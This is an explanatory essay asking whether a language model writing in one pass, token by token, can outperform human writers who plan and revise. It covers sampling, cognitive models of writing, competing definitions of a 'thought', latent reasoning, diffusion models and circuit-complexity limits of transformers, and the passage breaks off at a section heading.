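# Can a language model that produces one thought at a time beat people at tasks they solve in many steps?

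## How a language model writes and how a person writes

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When a user asks for a short story, a model can write it from the first word to the last without outlining, drafting or revising. People rarely write well that way. They plan, try out sentences, reread what they have and change it. Yet in some blind comparisons, readers prefer the model's text to that of trained writers.

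Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared human writers with a language model in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. The writers had no time limit. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that the researchers had trained further on each author's books, produced one excerpt per author. Readers who did not know the source of each excerpt chose the model's more often than not, and so did those with the same training as the writers. However, the study tested passages rather than whole stories, and the instructions specified what had to happen in them.

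### One token at a time

Engineers call the units of text tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may take several. To produce a text, a computer repeats four steps:

1. Software splits the text so far into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers.
2. The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. One such run from input to output is a forward pass.
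3. A small program outside the network converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in accordance with them. This is sampling.
4. The program adds the token to the end of the text, and the longer text becomes the input to the next forward pass.

The loop stops when the model draws a special token that marks the end of the text. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, components called attention heads inside each layer identify which words in the text are relevant to which others, and a larger block of artificial neurons then does the heavier calculation.

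Sampling deserves a closer look, because it is where a story takes one turn and not another. If z_i is the network's score for token i, the usual rule gives it the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, is a setting that the user or developer chooses. Suppose the text so far is "She opened the" and only three tokens are in play: "door" with a score of 2, "window" with 1 and "letter" with 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and as T approaches zero "door" wins every time. If the draw happens to yield "letter", the rest has to be a story with a letter in it. The same prompt can therefore lead to quite different stories on different runs.

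The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_n | x_1, …, x_(n−1)).

This identity holds for any distribution over texts, including the distribution of carefully revised ones, so writing from left to right does not rule out any text in principle. A perfect predictor of polished prose would produce it on the first attempt. But getting the next token right may take a lot of computation, and the network has only a single forward pass to do it in.

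Each layer of the model computes internal states for every token, and software normally keeps them in a cache. The next pass then has to process only the newest token, while the attention heads look up the stored states of the earlier ones. So the pass that produces the 300th token can use intermediate results from the 299 positions before it, as well as the words themselves. The cache only saves time, because the network could recompute the same states from the text. In standard models, computation at later positions can't change the states at earlier ones.

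A language model generates text in a loop that adds tokens and never changes earlier ones. A person who dislikes an opening sentence can delete it, but a model in this loop can at most write later that the sentence was a mistake. One-pass writing is text that a model produces this way, from left to right, with no notes beforehand and no revision afterwards. The name is a little misleading because each token takes one forward pass, so a 450-word English excerpt, which is roughly 600 tokens, takes about 600 passes.

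The network learns to predict in pretraining, when it works through vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and predicts each word from the words before it. After each block of text, the training program compares the predictions with the actual words and slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training of the same network on a smaller, chosen set of texts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper to the excerpt study, describes how the model was fine-tuned on the work of 30 living authors. The researchers bought the authors' e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. Then they trained the model to reproduce each passage from its description. They did not train it on the passages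 that the human writers had to emulate.

Prompting puts instructions and examples into the input without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning took 583 times as many tokens on average, but the result depended on it. When models were only prompted, trained readers clearly preferred the human excerpts.

Two additions to the basic loop bring it closer to the way people work. One is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is text the model writes before its answer. In 2022 Google researchers showed that models could solve harder problems when prompted to write out the steps. The model writes the trace with the same token-by-token loop, and because each token goes back into the input, later passes can build on what earlier ones worked out. The trace can also hold a plan or a failed draft that the reader never sees. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write useful traces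 without special prompting, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

The other addition is a scaffold, software outside the model that calls it repeatedly, divides up the work and stores the results. *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (Herd, 2023) describes an early example, AutoGPT. The user types in a goal, and the model follows a scripted prompt to break it into subgoals. The model works on a subgoal in further calls, then judges in another call whether the attempt succeeded. The program then tries again or moves on.

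### Planning, translating and reviewing

The best-known account of how people write is the model that Linda Flower and John Hayes published in 1980 and 1981. Designers of AI writing tools still use it. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell et al., 2025) sorts 109 papers on such tools by the model's four processes. *Planning* means generating ideas, organising them and setting goals for the text. *Translating* turns that material into prose. *Reviewing* means judging the text against the goals and changing it. A *monitor* oversees these three and controls when the writer switches between them. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno et al., 2026) splits planning into its three parts and reviewing into its two, which with translating makes six processes. It introduces a program that uses a writer's pauses, deletions and cursor movements to infer which process the writer is in.

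Any of these processes can interrupt any other, so people revise while they draft and plan while they revise. In *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025) single this out as one of the model's main lessons. Someone writing about a funeral may draft a sentence in which the widow laughs, read it back, find it better than the plan, and change the plan.

Hayes (2012) recalls in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* that the monitor, the part a language model seems most obviously to lack, was meant only to represent a difference between people. Some writers do all their planning before they start, while others mix planning with writing. The monitor was never supposed to control how the other processes did their work. Hayes later replaced it with task schemas, stored knowledge of how to go about a job such as revising, which instruction can change. In one experiment,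 he and David Wallace spent eight minutes teaching college freshmen what experienced revisers do, and the students' revisions improved dramatically.

Hayes also stopped treating planning and revision as separate processes. He argued that writing a plan involves the whole writing process, but produces a text that helps its author write another one. This is also a fair description of a language model's reasoning trace.

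All this work competes for the writer's attention. *Working Memory in Written Composition* (Kellogg, Whiteford and colleagues, 2013) reviews 17 years of research on how writing loads working memory, the limited store in which people keep material active while they use it. It uses the psychologist Alan Baddeley's division of this store into a central executive that directs attention, a phonological loop that holds words as inner speech, and a sketchpad for images. Planning, translating and reviewing all depend on the central executive. Translating also uses the loop, where a writer may hold a whole clause for several seconds to try it out. Planning uses the sketchpad when the ideas are concrete enough to picture. In young children, handwriting and spelling use so much of the executive's capacity that little remains for planning or correcting the text.

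Kellogg measured the mental load of writing in *Competition for Working Memory among Writing Processes* by interrupting people. College students wrote narrative, descriptive and persuasive texts while listening for sounds. At each sound they reported whether they had just been planning, translating ideas into words, or reviewing. Faster reactions to the sounds indicated more spare capacity. In the narratives, students had about equal capacity to spare during all three processes, presumably because people have so much practice in planning stories. So the load depends on the task and on the writer's experience with it. Still, the research as a whole suggests that people spread writing over time partly because they cannot plan, phrase and judge a text all at once.

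People can also write with hardly any plan, and young children often do. Hayes studied essays from grades 1 to 9 and found many in which each statement picks up something from the one before, with no overall topic. He modeled this kind of writing as a loop and turned it into a working Python program. The writer comments on whatever is in focus, adds the comment to the text, may or may not shift focus to that comment, and then either stops or repeats the process. This resembles a language model's token loop, so one might expect a system that only adds the next piece to drift. After sixth grade, most pupils wrote essays with a main topic and subtopics, and to model those Hayes had to add a store of topics still to be covered. A language model has no such separate store, but at every forward pass it has access to the whole text so far, while the child in Hayes's simplest model has only the current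 focus.

The excerpt study covers only part of the writing process in the Flower and Hayes model. Writers and prompted models received twenty sample passages, an account of the author's style and a detailed description of the content. For a passage in the style of Ottessa Moshfegh, the description said that the narrator loses a friend in the attacks of September 11, buys a television with a video recorder, and watches the footage repeatedly. The fine-tuned models also worked from a description of the content. The descriptions therefore supplied the ideas and much of the organisation. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that the task still demanded real composition, because fiction gets its effect from choices of word, syntax and framing that no prompt can specify. That seems right about translating ideas into text and the reviewing that goes with it. But they also concede that passages this short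 may not show plot, character development and structure, which are what writers plan most.

In everyday use, people and AI often split the work in a similar way. Yukita and colleagues argue that people who write with a model still plan and review, but delegate the writing. Herd similarly argues that the user provides the control the model lacks on its own by setting the goal, judging the output and deciding whether to try again.

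### The claim in four premises

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and nearly effortless, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and dependent on working memory. The division is only an analogy when applied to language models, because a model can produce the same results as human intuition or deliberation without working the way people do.

Herd suggested that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was a "better-than-human System 1". On this view, models produce text that a person would have to stop and think to write, and they do it with no real equivalent of stopping to think. Herd held the second claim tentatively, allowing that models probably have some limited forms of control over their thinking. Herd also expected GPT-4 to gain a great deal from an added System 2.

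In *LLMs may find it hard to FOOM*, an essay on whether AI could improve itself explosively, Dearnaley suggests why a model might write so well in one pass. The training data include encyclopedia articles and scientific papers that groups of people wrote slowly, with much debate and many rounds of editing. Dearnaley expects that a sufficiently capable model would learn to produce such texts in a single pass, without editing. This is a conjecture about a hypothetical, very large model, but it fits how pretraining works, because most of the text the network learns to predict is finished, with the deleted sentences already gone.

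Put together, these ideas make an argument with four premises:

1. The model has one thought at a time.
2. People need an organised sequence of thoughts to do the task.
3. The model's result is better than theirs.
4. The model ran no equivalent sequence.

A language model that produces one thought at a time can be superhuman at a multi-step task. "Superhuman" here means better than skilled people at a stated task, under stated conditions and by a stated measure. A model could be superhuman at writing 450-word pastiches but poor at writing novels.

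Whether the model has one thought at a time (premise 1) depends on what counts as a thought. If a thought is one forward pass, the model had about 600 of them while writing a short excerpt, and "one at a time" describes only their order. If a thought is the whole uninterrupted run from first word to last, the excerpt was a single thought, but a thought can then involve a lot of work.

Premise 3, that the model's result is better, has to be tested by comparing the model with skilled writers. The result may depend on the readers, the length of the text and how much of the planning is already in the prompt. The comparison also has to use the same task for which people need a sequence of thoughts. If they need it mainly to invent and structure a story, then better passages written from supplied content are little evidence that the model is better at that task.

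According to premise 4, the model did not run an equivalent sequence. The absence of a visible draft cannot settle whether that is true. It depends on what the network can work out internally before it produces the next token. If the network already represents the end of a sentence while producing the beginning, and that representation shapes the words in between, then it has done some planning internally and the premise is doubtful, regardless of how good the text is.

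Premise 2 describes how people work, which may not reflect what the task requires. People may need many steps because the task demands them, or because their working memory is too small to do it any other way. If working memory is the reason, a system with different limits might manage without the steps, which would help explain how a single pass could beat many steps of human thinking. Experiments that give the model more steps can help distinguish these explanations. If a reasoning trace before writing makes the text better, or a scaffold that has the model outline, draft and revise improves a long text, then the task itself benefits from an organised sequence. If neither helps much, the steps are more likely to be a way for people to work around their own limits. For stories and essays, judging whether the text improved depends on readers' taste. Proofs and computer programs allow a stricter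 test of the premise, because a proof checker or software tests can determine whether the extra steps produced a correct result.

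## What counts as one thought in a language model

Suppose a model is asked for a 450-word story and writes it straight through, in about 600 tokens and 30 sentences. If a thought is a forward pass, which produces one token, the story took about 600 thoughts. If a thought is a sentence, it took 30, and if a thought is the whole run, it took one. A thought could also be something inside the network that never appears in the text, in which case nobody can count thoughts by reading the story.

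Researchers use the word "thought" in all these senses. The choice of sense affects premise 1, that the model has one thought at a time, and premise 4, that it ran no equivalent of the organised sequence of thoughts that people need.

### One forward pass

The smallest candidate is a single forward pass, which turns the text so far into scores for the next token:

scores_t = f(x_1, …, x_t),

where f is the network and x_1 to x_t are the tokens up to that point. In the story, one pass yielded "letter" and another yielded a comma.

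In *Where is it like to be a language model?* (2026), the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan argues that the forward pass is the whole model. Sloan writes out the token loop as a short program in which one line runs the network and every other line is ordinary code. The network cannot detect whether it is inside a loop.

One might object that a pass is like a single bee, and that we should study the swarm instead. Sloan replies that a single pass, unlike a single bee, is complete and useful, since people would still eagerly consult models that could only answer with one token. This is persuasive for yes-or-no questions but less so for stories, where each pass produces at most one word. Sloan also denies that planning ahead counts against the view, because a network can't choose a token sensibly without some idea of what may follow. For example, the pass that makes "letter" likely may already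 involve some expectation about who sent it.

Sloan leaves the cache out of the model because it changes only the speed. But without the cache, each forward pass would repeat everything the earlier passes did, although a signal would still cross the same number of layers. One forward pass is therefore an exact unit of depth, but not of work.

People also can do only a limited amount of thinking in one short step. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, a dialogue between the online AI writers habryka and dxu, dxu says that neurons do not fire in neat forward passes, but a human brain can still do only a finite amount of computation in about half a second. That capacity can't explain how people pursue a goal for hours, so dxu concludes that general reasoning has to come from recurrence, in which the result of one step feeds into the next. If that is right, the limits of a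 single pass do not prove that a model cannot reason over many passes.

### One sentence or one step

People who study reasoning traces usually want a larger unit than the token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose the sentence because it is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps. They then measured how much each sentence matters to the final answer.

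They used a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they collected one correct and one incorrect trace. The average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At each sentence, they let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it. From the second group they used the runs in which the model wrote something with a different meaning, and they compared the final answers:

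importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A | S_i) ].

Here S_i is the original sentence and T_i is the model's replacement for it. The sign ≉ means the two differ in meaning. The final answer is A with the original sentence and A′ with the replacement. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when A and A′ have the same distribution and grows as their distributions differ more.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsider an earlier step changed the answers more than sentences that recall facts or calculate. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 needs. It was first heading for 20, counting four binary digits for each 6. In the thirteenth sentence it decided to convert the number to decimal, which sharply raised the chance of a correct answer and led it to 19, which is correct. An older method, which cuts the trace short and makes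 the model answer immediately, misses this effect because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence leads to. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary, and its main results rest on only twenty traces.

The same test would work on the story. Replacing "It was her brother's handwriting" with something else would probably change how most of the continuations end, while replacing "The kettle clicked off" would change few of the endings. A count of 30 thoughts gives both sentences the same weight.

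Researchers don't agree on where a step ends. *TRACES* (2026) lists four ways of splitting a reasoning trace and finds no consensus in the literature. In *When2Think* (2026), a thought is a stretch of text that follows one line of argument and contains several steps, and words like "Wait" or "Alternatively" mark the start of a new thought. In *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026), by contrast, "Wait" belongs with the sentences around it, and a new unit begins only when the strategy changes.

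The number of thoughts counted can change a great deal with the rule used to separate them. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) splits traces at paragraph breaks and finds that 82% of the paragraphs contain only one kind of mental process. In a sample of 100 traces, splitting at sentences instead raised the average number of units from 112 to 182. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by prompting the model to write one step per paragraph, so the model itself marks where each thought ends.

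All these definitions come from reasoning traces, in which the model writes sentences to work toward an answer. When a model writes a story in one pass, without a trace, every sentence is part of the finished story. "She put the kettle on" might be a step in the model's thinking or only the result of one, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone.

### One uninterrupted completion

A completion is everything the model produces between the prompt and the token that ends the text, without outside intervention. If one completion counts as one thought, the story is a single thought. This usage is close to everyday speech, as when the essay *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* describes questions that a person or a model can answer "in one take".

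This definition is too broad. A reasoning model writes its trace and its answer in the same run, so one thought would also include a 4,208-token trace with a plan, a mistake and a correction. A completion should count as one thought only if it is one-pass writing, to keep the contrast with people who draft and revise.

habryka and dxu disagree about whether a completion is a unit in any deeper sense. habryka can picture a model searching through possibilities over a full completion, but has trouble picturing it within one forward pass. Yet pretraining mostly rewards the prediction of the next token, and the network's own choices never enter the text it learns from. Training therefore never rewards it for picking a token that makes later ones easier to get right. habryka calls such a system a 1-token reasoner. An n-token reasoner would learn from its joint performance on n tokens in a row.

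habryka suggests that one could build a 2-token reasoner by having the model generate all plausible pairs of tokens and training it on the combined error of both. dxu asks whether this is just a 1-token reasoner with a larger vocabulary, in which ten tokens have become a hundred pairs. habryka thinks it isn't, because the model would still take the first token into account when producing the second. In a 100-token reasoner, the first 99 tokens would have to be right in their own places and also help the model produce the hundredth.

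Suppose a 100-token reasoner is writing the story and the letter has to burn within the next few sentences. It might mention a lit stove because the plot will soon require a fire. A 1-token reasoner might produce identical text, but mention the stove because stories like this one tend to include one.

dxu doubts that the distinction limits models much. The people who wrote the training texts had aims that stretched over many sentences, so a network that predicts their words well has to track those aims. dxu also points to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. It learned from searches that stopped after 800 positions, yet what it learned still improves its play in much larger searches. Skills that a system acquires on short stretches can therefore combine into longer ones. habryka agrees that this can happen, but doubts that next-token prediction teaches skills of that kind.

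A commenter on the dialogue objected that sampling token by token still draws from the model's distribution over whole texts. habryka replied that the issue is what training encourages, rather than which texts the model can produce. Both are right, but even next-token training adjusts early states to help later predictions to some extent, because later passes look up the states of earlier ones. Pretraining doesn't reward the model for choosing a word for the sake of later words, but the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models can, because it scores whole outputs. The label "1-token reasoner" therefore fits a model fresh from pretraining better than it fits a current chatbot.

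### A state that need not appear in words

*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (Jahrens and Martinetz, 2025) bases its definition of a thought on the fact that people often think something without saying it. A user might ask a chatbot to pick rock, paper or scissors and keep the choice secret for now. If the chatbot replies that it has picked one, and it really has, nearly all the probability for its next answer should already lie on one of the three words.

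A thought, they propose, is hidden information that influences the output and that the visible input does not determine. They measure it by conditional mutual information:

I(State_t; Y_t | X_1…t) = H(Y_t | X_1…t) − H(Y_t | State_t, X_1…t).

X_1…t stands for the tokens so far, State_t for the model's internal state and Y_t for its output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the output given only the tokens so far, and the second is the uncertainty given the internal state as well.

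Suppose a person playing rock-paper-scissors has secretly chosen scissors. An onlooker who considers all three options equally likely has log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of uncertainty about the choice. Someone who could read the person's mind would have none. The difference is 1.58 bits, so the person has a thought.

Nearly all current chatbots run on transformers, the kind of network described so far. In a transformer, the tokens determine the state: State_t = f(X_1…t). They also determine the cached states. Knowing the state therefore doesn't reduce the uncertainty that remains after reading the text. In the game, both terms are 1.58 bits, so the difference is zero. If the model picks rock 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly, both terms fall to about 0.57 bits and the difference is still zero. The move isn't chosen until the program outside the network draws a token.

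Jahrens and Martinetz illustrate this with a guessing game in which ChatGPT replied that it had thought of an actor. They continued the same conversation in several ways. In one, ChatGPT named Keanu Reeves as its choice. In another, the user asked whether the actor was Keanu Reeves, and ChatGPT answered no.

Suppose the network gives "brother" and "mother" equal chances after the words "The letter was from her" in the story. Two runs that reach this point with the same words have the same internal states, even if one goes on to write "brother" and the other "mother". Jahrens and Martinetz infer that, until the word is chosen, the network must either prepare for both stories at once, which leaves less capacity for each, or risk preparing for the wrong one. If they are right, a model may plan internally, but it can't settle on one of several equally likely plans until it produces a token that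 distinguishes that plan from the others.

Jahrens and Martinetz argue that fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting decision is fragile. The seed is the number from which the sampling program generates its random draws, so fixing it decides the whole conversation in advance. But the answer may change if the user asks "What is your choice?" instead of "What did you choose?"

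They accept that a hidden reasoning trace works, although it limits the choice to words. The formula's value is then zero, as before, if X includes the trace, but it can be 1.58 bits, as it was for the person, if X includes only what the user sees.

The definition fits secrets well, but it leaves out much of what people call thinking. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 23 and works out 391 internally before it produces the first digit. The question determines the answer, so the formula gives zero however much work the network did. Jahrens and Martinetz require hidden information to be undetermined by the input because they want to separate thoughts from reflexes and habits, but this also excludes every calculation that follows from the question. As a remedy, they propose adding a random vector to the input and training the model to make consistent choices for each vector. They expect this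 to improve planning but report no experiment. A measure of secret choices can't settle Premise 4, which is about the work a model does before it writes.

### Text as inner speech

Plato has Socrates define thought as the soul's talk with itself. The philosopher Cameron Buckner takes up this idea in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*. On this view, a language model is the counterpart of inner speech, one component of a mind alongside others such as memory, perception and imagination, rather than a thinker on its own.

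Buckner draws on an old dispute about why young children talk to themselves. The psychologist Jean Piaget saw this as an immature form of conversation, while Lev Vygotsky argued that it helps children solve problems and gradually turns into silent inner speech. For example, a child learning to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears. The rhyme keeps the steps in order and the child's attention on the next one, but it helps only because the child can also see and handle the laces and wants to get the shoes on.

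An experimental Google robot, Inner Monologue, works in a similar way. Other programs describe the scene in plain English and report whether the robot's last action succeeded. The language model reads this and writes the next step, such as an instruction to put the yellow block in the blue bowl. That sentence can count as a thought in a fairly full sense, because other parts of the system act on it and report back. In Buckner's account, a plain language model has no lasting goals or memories that carry over between conversations. If someone insults a chatbot and then deletes the insult from the prompt, no trace of it remains. On that view, the story about the letter would contain none of the model's own thoughts, although it might serve as material for a larger system's thinking.

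People differ in how much inner speech they have, and some report almost none. These people do worse on tasks such as judging rhymes, but they show no clear weakness in switching between tasks. Buckner therefore treats inner speech as one aid to reasoning among several. The comparison supports using written steps as an aid, but it does not show that thinking can happen only in words.

One could go further and argue that the word "thought" is misleading when applied to language models. Buckner comes close to this view, regarding speculation about the intelligence or rationality of the models themselves as misplaced. A person's thought usually has content, holds attention for a moment and can be rejected. In a model, these features don't all occur together. A forward pass happens at a definite moment but may produce only a comma, and a sentence has content but may only carry out something the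 network settled earlier. No definition keeps everything the word means for people, but premise 4 doesn't need the word, because one can ask directly whether the network did the work of planning and revising.

### Dots, latent reasoning and diffusion

The definitions give different counts for some unusual systems. Buckner reports that printing a row of meaningless dots before its answer can help a model solve problems it otherwise fails. Each dot takes a forward pass, so 50 dots are 50 thoughts under the smallest definition. They are zero thoughts if a thought must be a sentence or a step that a reader could identify. The formula of Jahrens and Martinetz also gives zero, because the dots carry no choice that the visible text leaves open. Readable text is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a model has done.

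Latent reasoning removes even the dots. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut. They note that the language areas of the human brain stay largely inactive during various reasoning tasks, and they wanted a model that could reason without turning every step into words. Where the ordinary loop adds a token to the input, Coconut feeds in the network's last internal state, a long list of numbers. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the loop as

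h_t = F(x, e_1, …, e_t), e_(t+1) = g(h_t),

where x is the question, F is the network, e_1 to e_t are the inputs it has already fed back to itself, and g either leaves the state h_t unchanged or converts it into a suitable input. After a set number of rounds, the model returns to ordinary words. Hao and colleagues call each such state a continuous thought. It has no inherent meaning in words, as *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out.

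Hao and colleagues trained their model on written reasoning steps and replaced these one by one with continuous thoughts. They tested it on puzzles built from made-up categories. For example, if every dax is a wug, every wug is a blicket and Rex is a dax, is Rex a blicket or a gorple? The model did better than one that wrote its steps out. The researchers concluded that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. If so, there is reason to doubt premise 1 for such a system, since it could have several thoughts in the same state.

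In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) repeated this kind of training with four small pretrained models and then removed the continuous thoughts. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. For GPT-2, the model Hao and colleagues had used, it stayed at 99%. The final answer already dominated the internal states at the first step, so the model had apparently found it in one forward pass and carried it through the later steps. By contrast, a two-layer model that learned the task from scratch fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without its continuous thoughts, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs that small models trained this way do keep several options open. A state called a "thought" can therefore contribute almost nothing to the answer or most of it, depending on how the model learned. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in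 chess, also questions whether models use these states as a scratchpad.

Jahrens and Martinetz's formula gives zero for all these models, even those that need the extra steps. Coconut draws no random tokens while it reasons silently, so the question determines every state.

Text diffusion models differ more from the ordinary loop, because they work on many tokens at once and can change what they have written. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes the common version. The model starts with a row of blanks, predicts them all at once, keeps its most confident predictions and tries the rest again. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) adds editing. Its model fills a blank when its confidence in the best candidate exceeds one threshold, and replaces an existing token when its confidence in a different one exceeds another. It works through the text in blocks, and in one setting it can revise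 earlier blocks based on later ones. If a later block mentions the mother's handwriting, the model could go back and change "brother" to "mother".

An ordinary model produces one token per forward pass. On a range of standard tests, Bie and colleagues' larger model averaged 5.93 tokens per pass in its fast mode and 3.64 in its more careful one. At those rates, the 600-token story would take about 100 or 165 passes. On a test of following instructions, which is perhaps closer to writing a story, the rates were only 2.24 and 1.41, so the story would take roughly 270 or 430 passes.

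Google released an experimental diffusion model, DiffusionGemma, in June 2026. Its developers O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) say in *DiffusionGemma* that it is up to four times faster than ordinary models. It starts from 256 random tokens and refines them all together (Google, *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*), so the story would need three such blocks. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reports that the model writes lower-quality text than conventional models do.

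In a diffusion model, one forward pass can change every sentence in a block, so the sentences don't arrive one at a time. The reader still receives one completion, but the model has revised it over several passes. The random starting tokens might also carry a choice that the prompt doesn't determine, which would meet Jahrens and Martinetz's condition if X includes only the prompt. Premise 4 is therefore doubtful for such a model, though not plainly false. The model revises when it replaces a word because another has become more probable, but a writer who decides that the letter should come from the mother is judging the story against an aim.

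### Premises 1 and 4 under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the story about the letter, as an ordinary model wrote it from left to right.

| A thought is … | Thoughts in the story | Premise 1: one thought at a time | Premise 4: no equivalent sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| one forward pass | about 600 | True | Doubtful: the passes form a long sequence and can use one another's results |
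| one sentence or step | about 30, or fewer with larger steps | True of the order in which the sentences appear | Doubtful: there is a sequence, but it contains no discarded draft |
| one completion without a trace or revision | 1 | True by definition | Open: the run may contain planning that nobody sees |
| an internal state that shapes later words | unknown | Open: one state may hold several options | Open: only experiments on the network can settle it |
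| hidden information that the input does not determine (Jahrens and Martinetz) | 0 | False: there are no thoughts | True, but only because the definition excludes all work that follows from the text |
| inner speech within a larger system (Buckner) | 0 for the model alone | False for the model alone | True for the model alone, but a larger system could run such a sequence |

From here on, one thought means one completion that reaches the reader in full, with no reasoning trace or revision. This definition best captures why the comparison with human writers is surprising, since they plan and revise and the model visibly does neither. A model that writes a plan before the story has more than one thought, and so does a scaffold that calls the model several times. Premise 1 is then true by definition for one-pass writing, and premise 4 depends on what the network computes during the run.

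## What a model can work out before it produces the next token

Premise 4 is that a model writing in one pass runs no equivalent of the steps people need. The network's design limits how many such steps it could run out of sight. Every forward pass goes through the same layers, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard sum. Within a layer, the computer can work on every token of the text at once, but it has to run the layers one after another. A single pass therefore does a lot of parallel work and relatively little serial work.

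### What a fixed number of layers rules out

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to explain the difference. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, so several people could share the work. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so extra people don't help. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but more processors speed up only the stack.

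They also give a more exact example, Rule 110, a pattern of black and white cells that grows row by row. Eight rules determine the colour of each cell from the three cells above it. Finding the colour of a cell in the thousandth row generally requires working through the rows before it, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

Theorists study such problems with circuits, which are networks of simple gates whose wires run from the inputs to the outputs and never loop back. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path through it, which is the serial depth of the computation. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve while their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits may use gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs.

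Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass of a transformer stays within this class. They replaced the network, layer by layer, with a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2d_⊕) · d,

where d is the number of layers and d_⊕ is the depth of a circuit that adds up n numbers, one for each token of input. Since d_⊕ does not grow with n, neither does the total. If d_⊕ were 5, say, a network with 60 layers would need a circuit of depth 3 + 19 × 60 = 1,143, for a prompt of ten words or of ten thousand. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper. If a problem needs a chain of steps that keeps growing with the input, a single pass must fail on it once the input is long enough.

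The result assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, about log n bits each. Using it to show that a network can't do a task also requires a proof that the task lies outside TC⁰, and such proofs are scarce. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, but nobody has proved it. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), for example, leaves open what TC⁰ circuits can do with knowledge that passes through a deep tree of prerequisites.

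More important for writing, the theory is about worst cases. Liu and colleagues concede that a parallel method may solve most instances that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. Unlike a Sudoku, which has one right solution, an essay has many acceptable versions, and no theorem shows that writing a good one needs a long chain of steps.

A transformer can get past this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, first showed that without these steps the limit is tighter than TC⁰ if the network's numbers have a constant number of bits. They then proved that a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, it can write down the result of one gate at a time and read it back to compute later gates.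 In their experiments, written steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeatedly squaring a number or combining a series of shuffles, especially in networks with few layers.

The number of steps also matters. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that a number of steps logarithmic in the input's length adds little power. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is about ten steps. Under standard conjectures, a transformer limited to that many can't tell, in general, whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another. A transformer becomes significantly more capable on serial problems when the number of steps is proportional to the input's length.

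Each layer can use only the cached states from earlier passes that the layers below it produced. If the network reaches a conclusion at layer 50, the first 50 layers of the next pass have no access to it. Once the model outputs the conclusion as a token, that token becomes input to the next pass, and every layer can build on it.

A story written in a single draft is an in-between case. Its 600 forward passes form a long chain, but only the story's text is fed back into the first layer. Suppose the network has worked out in its upper layers that the letter came from the mother, but the text hasn't mentioned it yet. Later passes can use this conclusion only in their own upper layers, or they have to work it out again.

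### Counting the steps in one pass

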